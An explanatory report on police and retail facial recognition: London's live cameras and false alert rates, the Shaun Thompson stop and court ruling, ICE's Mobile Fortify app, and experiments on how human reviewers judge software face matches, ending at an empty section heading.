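American police at least have official guidance against arresting people on a match alone, such as the Justice Department's model policy described in Biometric Update's *Nevada facial recognition project draws scrutiny over privacy, police oversight*. Jager's testimony shows that the officer who answers a casino's call may never receive such guidance. Rite Aid had a training policy for its staff, but the training did not cover how to judge a match, which the company asked them to do before confronting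 a customer.

Shop staff do not need probable cause to ask someone to leave, and a wrongly flagged customer may lose access to a pharmacy without any official knowing. Police can detain a person for much longer than private staff can, so an officer who receives a private match has a duty to check it independently. The Peppermill's guards are responsible for detaining Killinger after he showed them his licence. Jager is more responsible than the guards for the hours in jail, because he had the power to end the detention and more evidence that they were wrong. His supervisor, who approved the arrest after hearing that both licences were valid, shares the blame.

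The two kinds of victim also differ in what they can do afterwards. Killinger knew why the guards had stopped him, had a recording of nearly everything Jager said, and could sue, although qualified immunity protects officers from many such claims. Rite Aid did not tell customers that it used facial recognition, and it instructed employees not to reveal it. A customer whom staff followed around the shop or told to leave might never have learned that a match was the reason, and without knowing that, could not have asked the company to correct it.

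## London and US immigration enforcement: matches acted on in the street

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) normally announce their face searches in advance, unlike Rite Aid, which hid its searches from customers. The Met also put up signs and publish the results of each deployment, so outsiders can see how often matches were wrong. US immigration agents also act on matches in the street, using a phone app called Mobile Fortify. Much less is public about the app's errors. A senior member of Congress says officials told his committee that a match can take precedence over a birth certificate.

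### How London's cameras work

The Met began trials of live facial recognition in 2016 and made it a regular tool in January 2020. Its present rules date from September 2024. High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) described these rules in their ruling on a legal challenge, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*.

Each deployment starts with a watchlist. Police may use the cameras in crime hotspots or places where missing people are likely to be, to protect an event or a site such as an airport, or to find someone when they have specific intelligence that the person is nearby. The purpose determines who goes on the list. In a crime hotspot, it can include people wanted by the courts, suspects in serious crimes, and people under court orders who could be arrested for breaking them. Between September 2024 and May 2025, the average watchlist had 15,537 entries.

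If a passer-by does not score above the threshold against anyone on the list, the system immediately deletes the template and blurs the face on the operator's screen. The threshold was 0.6 until June 2024 and has been 0.64 since 25 July 2024.

A score above the threshold produces an alert. Trained officers then compare the two pictures, consider whether a factor such as lighting could have caused a false match, and decide whether to approach the person. Under the Met's policy, an alert must not lead automatically to a stop, and it is not enough by itself to justify an arrest, search or detention. Officers should make further enquiries first. If the person refuses to cooperate and an officer honestly believes that an immediate arrest is necessary, the enquiries can come after the arrest. The College of Policing's national guidance, *Live facial recognition*, also leaves identification to police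 staff.

However, the policy also sets a "general expectation" that officers will engage with the person. This may mean only a short conversation, but it makes approaching the person the normal response to an alert. An officer who doubts a match may therefore find it easier to ask for proof of identity than to let the person walk on.

Police delete the watchlist within 24 hours and, with some exceptions, the video within 31 days. A wrongly matched person's picture therefore does not stay on a list for months and cause more alerts, as photographs did at Rite Aid.

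### False alerts per scan and per alert

Between September 2024 and September 2025, the cameras scanned over three million faces and police made 962 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Ten alerts were false. The Met gives a false alert rate of 0.0003 per cent, which is the share of all scanned faces. Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, reports 2,077 alerts in 203 deployments, so about 0.5 per cent of alerts, or one in 208, were false.

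Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things. The share of scans is the chance that an innocent passer-by sets off an alert. It is tiny partly because nearly everyone who walks past looks unlike anybody on the list. The share of alerts is the chance that a given alert is wrong, so it is the better guide to how much an officer should trust a match.

In a trial between February and July 2026, the British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The software produced one alert, which was false.

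| | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts as a share of scans | False alerts as a share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| British Transport Police, February to July 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0002% | 100% |

The railway trial produced slightly fewer false alerts per scan than the Met, but its only alert was false. One alert is too few to measure accuracy, but the contrast shows that the share of alerts that are false depends on how many wanted people walk past, as well as on the software. The Met sends its cameras to crime hotspots, where it expects to find people on its watchlist.

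False alerts fell from 87.5 per cent of the Met's alerts in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025, according to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. From January to early September 2024 there was one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and since then there has been roughly one for every 300,000. The higher threshold is probably part of the reason. It may also have caused the cameras to miss more wanted people, which the number of false alerts does not measure.

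In April 2026 the Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said the cameras had produced 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in 2025 (Metropolitan Police, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*). Police have since put the number of faces that year at 4.2 million. The force's records label these counts as estimates, and someone who walks past twice may be counted twice. By November 2026 live facial recognition had contributed to more than 3,000 arrests since 2024, and over 2,000 of those arrested had appeared in court, according to UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London*.

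Many correct alerts do not lead to an arrest. The first four deployments listed in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), all in early January, scanned about 61,000 faces and produced 33 alerts, none of which the force recorded as false. Officers made 15 arrests and took no action in 14 cases. One alert is listed as true but "unconfirmed", so the count of true alerts can include some that police have not verified.

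Eight of the ten false alerts in the Met's annual report involved Black people. The Met wrote that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people at risk of a false alert were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about once in 18 times. If 30 per cent were, it would do so about once in 630 times. Ten cases are too few to show whether the cause is the software, the people on the watchlist or the places police chose for the cameras, but they justify collecting the figures needed to find out.

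### How well officers screened the alerts

For their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, Fussey and Murray (2019) of the University of Essex watched officers handle alerts at six of the Met's early trials. They analysed 42 alerts. Officers compared the pictures and rejected 16 matches as not credible. They tried to stop the other 26 people, whose matches they judged credible, but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, eight had been matched correctly and 14 had not.

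Officers who had looked at both faces and decided to act were wrong in 14 cases out of 22, or 64 per cent. Police confirmed only 19 per cent of the 42 alerts as correct. The other 81 per cent cannot all be counted as errors, because four of the people flagged were never identified. The Met preferred to divide errors by the number of faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about one in 1,000. That rate describes the software's effect on the crowd but doesn't measure how well officers judged the alerts.

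If all 16 matches the officers rejected were wrong, they caught 16 of 30 false alerts. Their checks were a useful filter, but far from enough to make up for software that was wrong most of the time. Fussey and Murray found that officers tended to presume they should intervene after an alert.

The recent figures suggest that officers have not become much better at rejecting false alerts. According to Holgate and Farbey, there were 12 false alerts between 1 January and 10 October 2025, and police did not approach the person in four of those cases, so officers caught at most a third of the errors. The numbers are small, and today's false alerts may be harder to reject because the higher threshold lets through only close lookalikes. But the fall in mistaken stops since the trials seems to come mainly from the software and its settings, which now send officers few wrong matches.

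Officers still need training to handle the remaining wrong matches. In November 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office rated the Met's data protection arrangements for live facial recognition "reasonable". It also found that the force did not refresh officers' training in the technology or officially record who had completed it, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

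### Shaun Thompson and his brother

On 23 February 2024 Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who tries to keep young Londoners out of violence, walked past facial recognition cameras near London Bridge. The software matched him with his brother, which led officers to him. The brother was on the watchlist because a court had issued a warrant for his arrest after he broke bail conditions. Police suspected the brother of seriously injuring Thompson.

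The software is known to be weak at telling close relatives apart, as the National Academies' test with two sisters showed. The officers had doubts about the match. Holgate and Farbey record that the officers still questioned Thompson, made him prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. They let him go after checking police records about his brother. A picture of Thompson's passport on his phone confirmed his identity.

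The campaign group Big Brother Watch, which supported his legal case, gives a harsher account in *Met Police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition*. It says officers held him for almost 30 minutes and repeatedly demanded fingerprints although he had shown them several identity documents. The judges' shorter account omits how long the stop lasted and when he produced the passport picture.

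The officers had good reason to speak to Thompson, because he looked very like a man wanted over a violent offence. Threatening to arrest him when they already suspected he was somebody else is much harder to justify. The officers chose to make that threat, even though the software was responsible for the alert. Unlike Officer Jager in Reno, they eventually accepted evidence against the match and did not take Thompson to a police station.

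The Metropolitan Police often says that nobody has ever been arrested because of a false alert, including in its June 2026 *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*. That is an important difference from the American cases, but it leaves out people like Thompson, whom officers stopped, questioned and threatened with arrest.

### What the High Court decided

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the Met to court in May 2024. The force then reviewed its policy and replaced it that September. In December 2024 the two sides agreed to settle the part of the claim about the stop, with the Met paying Thompson an undisclosed sum, so no court ruled on whether officers had treated him lawfully.

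The rest of the case challenged the new policy. The claimants argued that it gave officers so much discretion over where to put the cameras and whom to look for that it did not count as law under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the rules on purposes, watchlists, locations and senior approval together prevent arbitrary decisions.

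The ruling is narrower than Rowley suggested when he called it a major victory for public safety. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, points to significant questions the claim left unanswered, and Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues make a similar point. The claimants did not ask the court to decide whether the cameras' benefits justified the intrusion, or whether the Met had fulfilled its legal duty to consider equality.

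The court also did not examine whether officers follow the policy. Carlo said in a statement that she had seen police stop people for covering their faces near the cameras, and that an officer at London Bridge in February 2024 acknowledged that covering one's face was legal but called it "suspicious activity". The judges refused to admit the statement, partly because it concerned practice and the claim was about the written rules. The court ruled that the rules are clear enough to be lawful, but officers may still sometimes ignore them.

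The claimants planned to appeal, according to Big Brother Watch. The Met is expanding its use of the technology. A pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and the force plans to install more cameras in the West End. In November 2026 the government announced a law on police facial recognition and a watchdog that could stop forces from using it if they break the rules, according to LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital*. The law would also require independent tests for bias.

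### Mobile Fortify

In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents choose whom to scan. An agent photographs someone with a phone app, Mobile Fortify, which sends the image to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another agency in the Department of Homeland Security. CBP's systems compare the face with government records and return possible matches and personal details. The app can also capture fingerprints and photograph identity documents, according to La Nación's *El nuevo método del ICE para identificar migrantes*.

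The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology* describes a July operation in Lake Worth, Florida, which a Wall Street Journal reporter watched. ICE officers photographed two Guatemalan men whom a state trooper had stopped, and the facial recognition app indicated that one had received a notice to appear in court. CBP had adapted the technology from systems at airports and border crossings, where travellers present documents and expect a check.

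A false match in the street can affect a US citizen who has never had any dealings with immigration officials. The risk grows with the size of the database, and a version of the app for local police searches more than 250 million records. Suppose that the false match rate is one in 100 million and each search covers every record. Each search would then return 2.5 wrong people on average:

250,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 2.5

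At the same rate, a London watchlist of 16,000 would produce one false match in about 6,250 searches. The real difference may be smaller, because ICE's system may search only part of the records, and a close-range photograph allows a stricter threshold than footage of a moving crowd. But London's low false alert rate is not evidence that Mobile Fortify is equally reliable.

Even a correct match may not settle whether somebody can be deported. It can link a person to an old visa record, but that person may since have become a citizen. In the arrest of "Nick" in Jacksonville, an officer also drew the wrong conclusion from a correct match.

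### Whether ICE treats a match as definitive

The main evidence comes from Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, who said ICE officials had told the committee that an apparent match was a "definitive" determination of a person's status. If the app identified someone as an alien, he said, "an ICE officer may ignore evidence of American citizenship—including a birth certificate". Common Dreams quotes his statement, and 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports that ICE told lawmakers to trust the app over a birth certificate.

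The statement comes from an opponent of the app, but it is strong evidence of what ICE officials told Congress. It is weaker evidence of what agents learned in training or do in the street. Under its wording, an officer "may" ignore the evidence, so officers remain free to consider it.

The Department of Homeland Security has since described the app very differently. La Nación reported in June 2026 that, according to the department, matches are advisory, officers must confirm them using other information, and a match is neither the sole nor the main basis for enforcement. An officer who followed that description could not dismiss a birth certificate because of a match. Either ICE changed its position, or what its officials told Congress differs from the department's formal policy. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Investigating ICE's Use of Mobile Fortify* describes a lawsuit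 seeking records on how agents use the app. Those records could show what agents have been told.

A genuine birth certificate should make an officer less confident in a match that contradicts it, because the person carrying it is more likely to be the citizen it names than someone who borrowed it. ICE could argue that a birth certificate is poor proof of identity, since it normally has no photograph and somebody could carry another person's. That is a reason to check whether the certificate belongs to the person who presents it, for example against a driving licence or passport, but it does not make the match correct.

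CBP, which built the app, does not itself treat face matches as definitive and checks federal identity documents when there is a problem with a match, according to a coalition of organisations in a letter published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group. The letter's signatories said they knew of no other US law enforcement agency whose policy allowed a match to be final (EPIC (2025)).

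### Known errors and the department's reply

In the best-documented error, in Oregon in 2025, agents used Mobile Fortify on a woman they had detained, and it returned two different names, both wrong. A CBP official described this in testimony that 404 Media obtained. The agents should have realized from the second result that at least one name was wrong. If they had scanned her only once, they would have had a wrong name and no conflicting result to reveal the error.

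The coalition's letter cites a report that ICE wrongly decided a US citizen could be deported and gave as its reason "biometric confirmation of his identity". The quotation does not show whether the face match was wrong or whether officials misread the record it led to.

Two cases are far too few to estimate the app's error rate. The department says agents have used the app more than 100,000 times, according to The Independent, but that count doesn't show how often it was wrong. An error rate of one in 1,000 would mean about 100 wrong identifications, while one in 100,000 would mean about one.

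The department calls Mobile Fortify a lawful tool for accurate identification and says it speeds up arrests and leads to fewer detentions of people with legal status. This is plausible, because an agent who can quickly confirm that somebody has a valid visa does not need to take them to an office to check. But the benefit depends on agents believing documents when the app fails to recognise somebody or misidentifies them. Without figures on how many people agents released or detained after a scan, nobody outside the department can weigh the time saved against the mistakes.

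Democrats have tried to restrict the app. In January 2026, Bennie Thompson introduced a bill that would bar the Department of Homeland Security from using such apps away from ports of entry and require it to destroy biometric data taken from US citizens, according to Biometric Update's *Lawmakers move to rein in ICE’s use of mobile facial recognition*. A fact sheet for the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act* calls the app unproven.

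The department has instead moved to widen access to facial recognition. In June 2026, Cox (2026) reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE planned to offer a related app to potentially more than 1,000 state and local agencies. Two weeks later, Anderson (2026) reported in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that some local police already had access. ICE has authorised these officers to carry out some immigration duties.

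The local version gives officers less information. According to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*, it shows the officer either an instruction not to detain the person for ICE or a reference code for getting more information from the agency. The code is safer than a message that the person is deportable, provided that the ICE staff who take the officer's call look for evidence beyond the match. Only reading out the record that the software found would not corroborate the match.

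### How the two approaches compare

London's closest equivalent to Mobile Fortify is a six-month pilot that began in late 2026. A hundred officers can photograph a person with a police phone and search the Met's custody photographs. According to UKNIP, they must first try all other reasonable ways to identify the person and may not scan people at random.

| | Met live cameras | Met phone pilot | Mobile Fortify |
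|---|---|---|---|
| Who is scanned | Everyone who walks past | Certain suspects who will not give a reliable identity, and people already arrested or detained | People an agent chooses to photograph |
| What the software searches | A watchlist of about 16,000 | Custody photographs | Federal records, more than 250 million in the version for local police |
| What a match means under the rules | Not enough by itself for an arrest, a search or detention | An officer must weigh it with other information | "Definitive", as ICE reportedly told Congress, or advisory, as the department now says |

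In the pilot, officers use the software when documents and questions have failed to establish who somebody is. Under ICE's reported position, a match can instead lead an agent to dismiss a document that would have settled the question. This matters most when the software is wrong. A passport picture helped to end the stop in Thompson's case, but an agent who regards the match as definitive has no reason to look at one.

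The two countries may differ less in practice than in their rules. Met officers doubted the match with Thompson but still threatened him with arrest, and in 2025 police approached people after most false alerts. ICE agents may often check documents, regardless of what their superiors told Congress. London's record is still better evidence of safe use, because the Met publishes its false alerts and says none has led to an arrest.

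The two approaches also place responsibility differently. A Met officer who arrests somebody on an alert alone, without the urgency the policy requires, breaks the force's rules and is personally to blame. If ICE officials did tell agents that a match overrides proof of citizenship, an agent who detains a citizen on that basis is following the agency's position, and the officials who adopted it bear more of the blame than the agent.

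## Experiments on people who check face matches

The Home Office and police in Detroit and London rely on people to catch the software's false matches. Psychologists have tested how well people do this, mostly by showing volunteers two photographs and asking whether they show the same person. Some experiments measure how well people tell faces apart without help, while others measure how much the software's result changes their decisions. A reviewer may accept a false match because the two faces are hard to tell apart, because the software reported a match, or both.

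### How well people match strangers' faces

People recognise friends and celebrities easily but find strangers much harder to recognise. Even with good photographs, the average person misjudges about 20 to 30 per cent of pairs of faces in standard tests, as Hua, Hancock and Carragher note in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025). Half the pairs in such tests usually show the same person, so someone who guessed would be wrong 50 per cent of the time.

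Checking a candidate list is harder still, because the software has chosen every face for its likeness to the person being searched for. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, built such lists from real Australian passport applications. Cognitec software searched more than a million passport photographs for each applicant and returned the eight most similar faces. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the weakest candidate with the applicant's previous passport photograph. Thirty-six students had to find the applicant or decide that the applicant was absent. They were right 45 per cent of the time with adults and 39 per cent with children. The two photographs of each adult were almost ten years apart on average, which made the task harder than a search with recent pictures.

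Twenty-four passport officers did the same kind of task. They checked candidate lists as part of their job and had worked at the passport office for eight years on average, but they did no better than untrained people. Seven specialist examiners, who had more training and spent much of their day comparing faces, scored about 20 percentage points higher in accuracy.

Better software can make the reviewer's job harder. Argueta and colleagues describe an experiment by Clothier and colleagues that compared lists of possible matches from older and newer algorithms. The newer algorithms' lists contained closer lookalikes, and people reviewing them were less likely to find the right person when he was listed and less likely to reject the whole list when he wasn't. In another experiment, by Heyer and colleagues, Australian government face examiners reviewed lists of 10, 50 and 100 photographs, all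 shorter than the list of 243 that included Robert Williams. The examiners made more false identifications and found fewer of the right people on longer lists.

Witnesses at a lineup do a similar task from memory. The 104 students in Argueta and colleagues' own experiment picked the right man from 55 per cent of the lineups that included him. When a lookalike took his place, they picked the lookalike 8 per cent of the time if he came from a database of 500, and 20 per cent of the time if he came from one of about 24,000. A pick multiplied the odds that the suspect was the culprit by 6.7 with the small database but only 2.7 with the large one. The Michigan database in Williams's case was about 2,000 times larger than the large one. The students had studied the man's photographs only minutes earlier, so a real witness may do worse.

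### How a label moves judgement

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested whether seeing a prior verdict changes how people judge two faces. They analysed answers from 343 volunteers in Maryland, who each rated 12 pairs on a seven-point scale from certainly different people to certainly the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to a computer for one group and to a human for another. The researchers assigned the labels regardless of whether the faces matched, so each pair carried one label for half the volunteers who saw labels and the opposite label for the other half.

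| What volunteers saw | Same-person pairs they accepted | Different-person pairs they accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people see a difference from how willing they are to answer "same". The theory assumes that each pair gives the viewer an impression of likeness, and that the viewer answers "same" when the impression is stronger than some personal cut-off. Sensitivity, or d′, measures how far apart the impressions from same-person and different-person pairs lie. The criterion, or c, is the position of the cut-off. A viewer with a low criterion accepts a weaker likeness, much as software does with a low threshold. The formulas are:

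d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

Here H and F are the shares of same-person and different-person pairs, respectively, that the viewer accepts, and z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. For pairs with the "same person" label, z(0.72) is 0.58 and z(0.25) is −0.67, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.25 and a criterion of about 0.05.

The labels shifted the criterion, so Howard and colleagues' volunteers needed less likeness to answer "same" when the label agreed. They could still tell the faces apart about as well as before, with differences in sensitivity within the margin of error. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, had studied similar labels and suspected that they drew attention away from the faces, but that should have lowered sensitivity. Telling reviewers to look harder is therefore unlikely to remove the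 effect.

The labels also caused fewer errors than the difficulty of the task itself. The volunteers mistook 19 per cent of different-person pairs for the same person when the pairs had no label, and 25 per cent when they were labelled "same person". About three quarters of the errors on labelled pairs would probably have happened anyway, and over-trust accounts for the rest.

Labels influence people more when faces are hard to see. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, repeated the experiment with 150 people and covered the lower half of one face in some pairs with a digital mask. Without masks, people judged 21 per cent of different-person pairs to be the same person when the label said "same person", and 16 per cent when it said "different people". With masks, the figures were 33 and 13 per cent. People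 were less accurate with masks but felt just as confident. A dark video frame also hides much of the face, though not in the same way, so reviewers may rely more on the software when the image makes it less reliable.

### Random scores and criminal records

Police software may show a reviewer each candidate's similarity score or criminal record. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) tested the effect of both on 149 American volunteers recruited online. In each of two simulated searches, the volunteers compared a real security-camera image of a suspect with three candidates and chose one or none. The candidates were presumably innocent lookalikes whom the researchers had found on the internet, so the correct answer was always "none of them".

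In one search, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Volunteers rated whichever face had the top score as more similar, giving it an average of 4.2 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 3.2 for whichever had the lowest. But the scores did not change whom they picked. Of the 110 people who chose somebody, 34.5 per cent chose the candidate with 98, 31.8 per cent the one with 90 and 33.6 per cent the one with 84. This may be because all three scores were high.

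In the other search, the researchers described one candidate as a parolee with convictions for similar crimes, one as a prisoner at the time of the crime and one as a former member of the Coast Guard. They again assigned the descriptions at random, but this time the descriptions affected people's choices. Of the 84 people who chose somebody, 51 per cent chose the man with similar convictions, 26 per cent the prisoner and 23 per cent the Coast Guard veteran. The 22 volunteers who chose the prisoner did so even though his on-screen description gave him an alibi. Many had probably not read it carefully, since only 21 of the 149 volunteers did well on a later attention check.

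The search with scores used white faces, the search with records used Black faces, and most of the volunteers were white. People find faces of another race harder to compare, and harder comparisons leave more room for bias, so it is too early to conclude that records bias reviewers more than scores do.

A detective may reasonably consider a suspect's record, but it is not evidence that two faces match. If a reviewer lets the record influence the comparison, and the detective then cites both the match and the record, the detective is counting the record twice.

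Professionals are susceptible too. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers shuffled the ranked lists that a fingerprint database had returned. Working examiners spent more time on whichever print was now at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

### Why people with good advice still do worse than the software

Hua and colleagues studied people who receive advice that is usually right. They showed 129 Americans 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Half of the pairs showed two different people. After each pair disappeared, participants said whether the faces belonged to the same person. They then saw the decision of a simulated facial recognition system and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. The researchers had truthfully told them that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time, so it was wrong on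 six of the 78 pairs.

| | Share correct | Pairs correct out of 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 65.3% | 51 |
| Participants with the system's advice | 78.9% | 62 |
| System alone | 92.3% | 72 |

The advice helped because the system was much better at the task than the participants were. They could have matched its score by copying every answer, but to do better they had to overrule it mainly on the six pairs it got wrong, and they could not tell which those were. They gave 16 or 17 wrong answers on average, so even if they accepted all six of the system's errors, at least ten of their mistakes came from rejecting correct advice.

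Participants also accepted bad advice. On the six pairs the system got wrong, they were less accurate after seeing its decision than before, because some gave up a correct answer. They switched to the system's wrong answer a third of the time when they had called their first answer a guess, but only 7 per cent of the time when they had felt definite about it.

Time pressure made people rely on the system more. They changed their answer on 17.7 per cent of pairs after a two-second look, compared with 14.8 per cent after ten seconds. On the pairs the system got wrong, its advice reduced the number of correct answers by 44 per cent after two seconds and 31 per cent after ten. That difference was not statistically significant. But the system made only two errors at each time limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. A shop guard or an officer beside a live camera has to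 decide quickly, whereas the detectives who sought the arrests of Robert Williams and Robert Dillon had months.

People override face recognition software even when it makes no errors. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, showed 110 Londoners 160 pairs of faces, along with the output of a system that got every pair right. The researchers had told them that the system was over 99.9 per cent accurate, but nobody scored 100 per cent. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, found that people with more trust in automation gained more from a system's advice. However much they trusted the system, the average participant did worse than it did. Only a relatively skilled subgroup, when helped by the system, did better than both the system alone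 and their own unaided performance.

Volunteers in these experiments would have scored higher by trusting the software more, because it was right about more than nine pairs in ten. The wrongful arrests came from trusting facial recognition too much in a different task. In a large police search, the top candidate can easily be wrong more often than right.

### Which false matches get past a reviewer

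Edakoth and colleagues used pairs of people whom commercial software confuses, whereas Howard, Barragan, Hua and their colleagues invented the errors in their experiments. Edakoth's team ran four algorithms on good photographs of about 2,000 people, made almost nine million comparisons, and sorted the false matches into three bands. Pairs in the lowest band would pass a threshold with a false match rate of one in 1,000 but not one in 10,000, and pairs in the highest band would pass at one in 100,000 but not one in a million.

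The experiment used the three pairs in each band that each algorithm scored highest. In it, 801 untrained reviewers judged 12 pairs each, nine false matches and three true ones. They accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches in the lowest band and 21 per cent in the highest. Between those bands, their sensitivity fell from 1.81 to 1.24, meaning the faces were harder to tell apart, and their criterion fell from 0.46 to 0.18, meaning they were also readier to call two faces the same.

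In Edakoth and colleagues' figures, detection fell from 91.5 to 79 per cent at the strictest setting. They write that detection rates fell by more than half, which the figures support only if it means that misses more than doubled.

The reviewers never saw the algorithm's decision or score, so the experiment measures their ability to match faces rather than over-trust. A reviewer who knows the software reported a match might accept more of these pairs, as Howard and colleagues' volunteers did when shown a "same person" label.

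Stricter thresholds produce far fewer false matches, so a higher share of misses does not mean that they are worse. Out of a million comparisons between different people, 1,000 would pass a threshold with a false match rate of one in 1,000, and 100 of those would also pass the next threshold, leaving 900 in the lowest band. The table continues the calculation. The share of misses for the middle band follows from the sensitivity and criterion that Edakoth and colleagues report for it.

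| Band of false match rates | False matches per million comparisons | Share that reviewers accept | False matches that survive review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 8.5% | 77 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 90 | about 10% | 9 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 9 | 21% | 2 |

If the software's threshold allowed one false match in 1,000 comparisons, about 88 false matches per million comparisons would get past both the software and the reviewer. At one in 100,000, about two would. Each total could be up to one higher, because the experiment left out pairs that would pass a threshold of one in a million. The figures are upper estimates for photographs this good, since the researchers chose the hardest pairs in each band.

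Reviewers also accepted only 67 per cent of the true matches. The true matches in the test were the ones the algorithms scored lowest, so reviewers would probably recognise more of the typical ones. Three quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may also have inclined reviewers to answer "different".

These rates show how much a check could help in a large search. In the earlier worked example, a search of 10 million photographs at a false match rate of one in a million returned 10 wrong candidates and 0.475 right ones on average. Reviewers who accept 21 per cent of the wrong candidates and 67 per cent of the right ones leave 2.1 wrong and 0.32 right:

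0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 2.1) = 13 per cent

The check raises the chance that an accepted candidate is the culprit from one in 22 to about one in eight, but most of the people the reviewer approves are still innocent. The wrong candidates in such a search would also resemble the culprit more closely than any pair in the experiment, and a video frame would be worse than the experiment's photographs.

Reviewers caught more errors from some algorithms than from others of similar accuracy. In the highest band, the published figures imply that reviewers accepted about 17 per cent of the false matches from two of the algorithms and 29 per cent of those from another. A police force that chooses software by error rate alone could therefore buy a product whose errors its staff struggle to catch.

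### Trained examiners and independent judgements

The evidence for skill at matching faces is strongest for trained examiners. White and colleagues tested only seven, but larger studies found similar results. In tests that NIST describes, professional examiners did better than both students and people with an interest in facial recognition but no examiner training. The examiners also did better with 30 seconds than with two seconds. In *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage*, Noyes (2025) tested 61 examiners and 39 professional teams on 20 pairs of faces in which one face was masked. Both groups did better than the comparison participants.

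Stewart and Kukucka cite research showing that training brings small and inconsistent gains, so a short course may not turn a detective into an examiner. Some of the examiners' advantage may come from natural ability, which an agency can test for when it hires. According to Stewart and Kukucka, even professional examiners are wrong about 30 per cent of the time in simulated searches.

Another remedy is to collect the person's judgement and the software's separately and then combine them. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, did this with ratings of 84 face pairs by 73 people, from students to forensic examiners, none of whom saw the software's scores. The researchers converted the scores to the scale of the human ratings and averaged the two. They measured accuracy as the chance that a same-person pair gets a higher rating than a different-person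 pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The software alone scored 0.947. Averaging its ratings with each person's raised the mean score to 0.962, but about a quarter of these combinations did worse than the software alone, and the worst scored 0.874. The researchers then used the average only for people whose accuracy was within 0.092 of the software's, and used the software alone in all other cases. The mean rose to 0.969, and no result fell below the software's score. People who were somewhat less accurate than the software could still improve the result because they made different mistakes.

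An agency could not simply adopt that limit. The researchers chose it using the same data they used to measure the gain, and in a second test, with 184 people, the best limit was about twice as wide. The main test also used software from 2015. Today's algorithms are much better, so fewer people would come close enough to their accuracy to improve the results.

NIST also reported that the best results in an earlier study came from combining examiners with an algorithm. But Fysh and Bindemann point out that such studies differ from ordinary practice, in which a person checks a decision the machine has already made. In police work, the software has chosen the candidates, so every reviewer starts with a hint that they might match.

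A second human reviewer can be more independent than the first, but only if they don't know the first reviewer's answer. Howard and colleagues found that a human's verdict swayed volunteers as much as a computer's, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people than said they distrusted computers. In Williams's case, the supervisor who approved the match within four minutes knew which candidate the analyst had chosen. Stewart and Kukucka recommend not telling the second reviewer the first one's answer.

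Another suggestion is to add photographs of people who cannot be guilty, such as lookalikes who died before the crime. A reviewer who picked one would show that their judgement was unreliable, just as a witness does by picking a filler from a lineup. Nobody appears to have tested this with face searches.

### Hidden scores and warnings about errors

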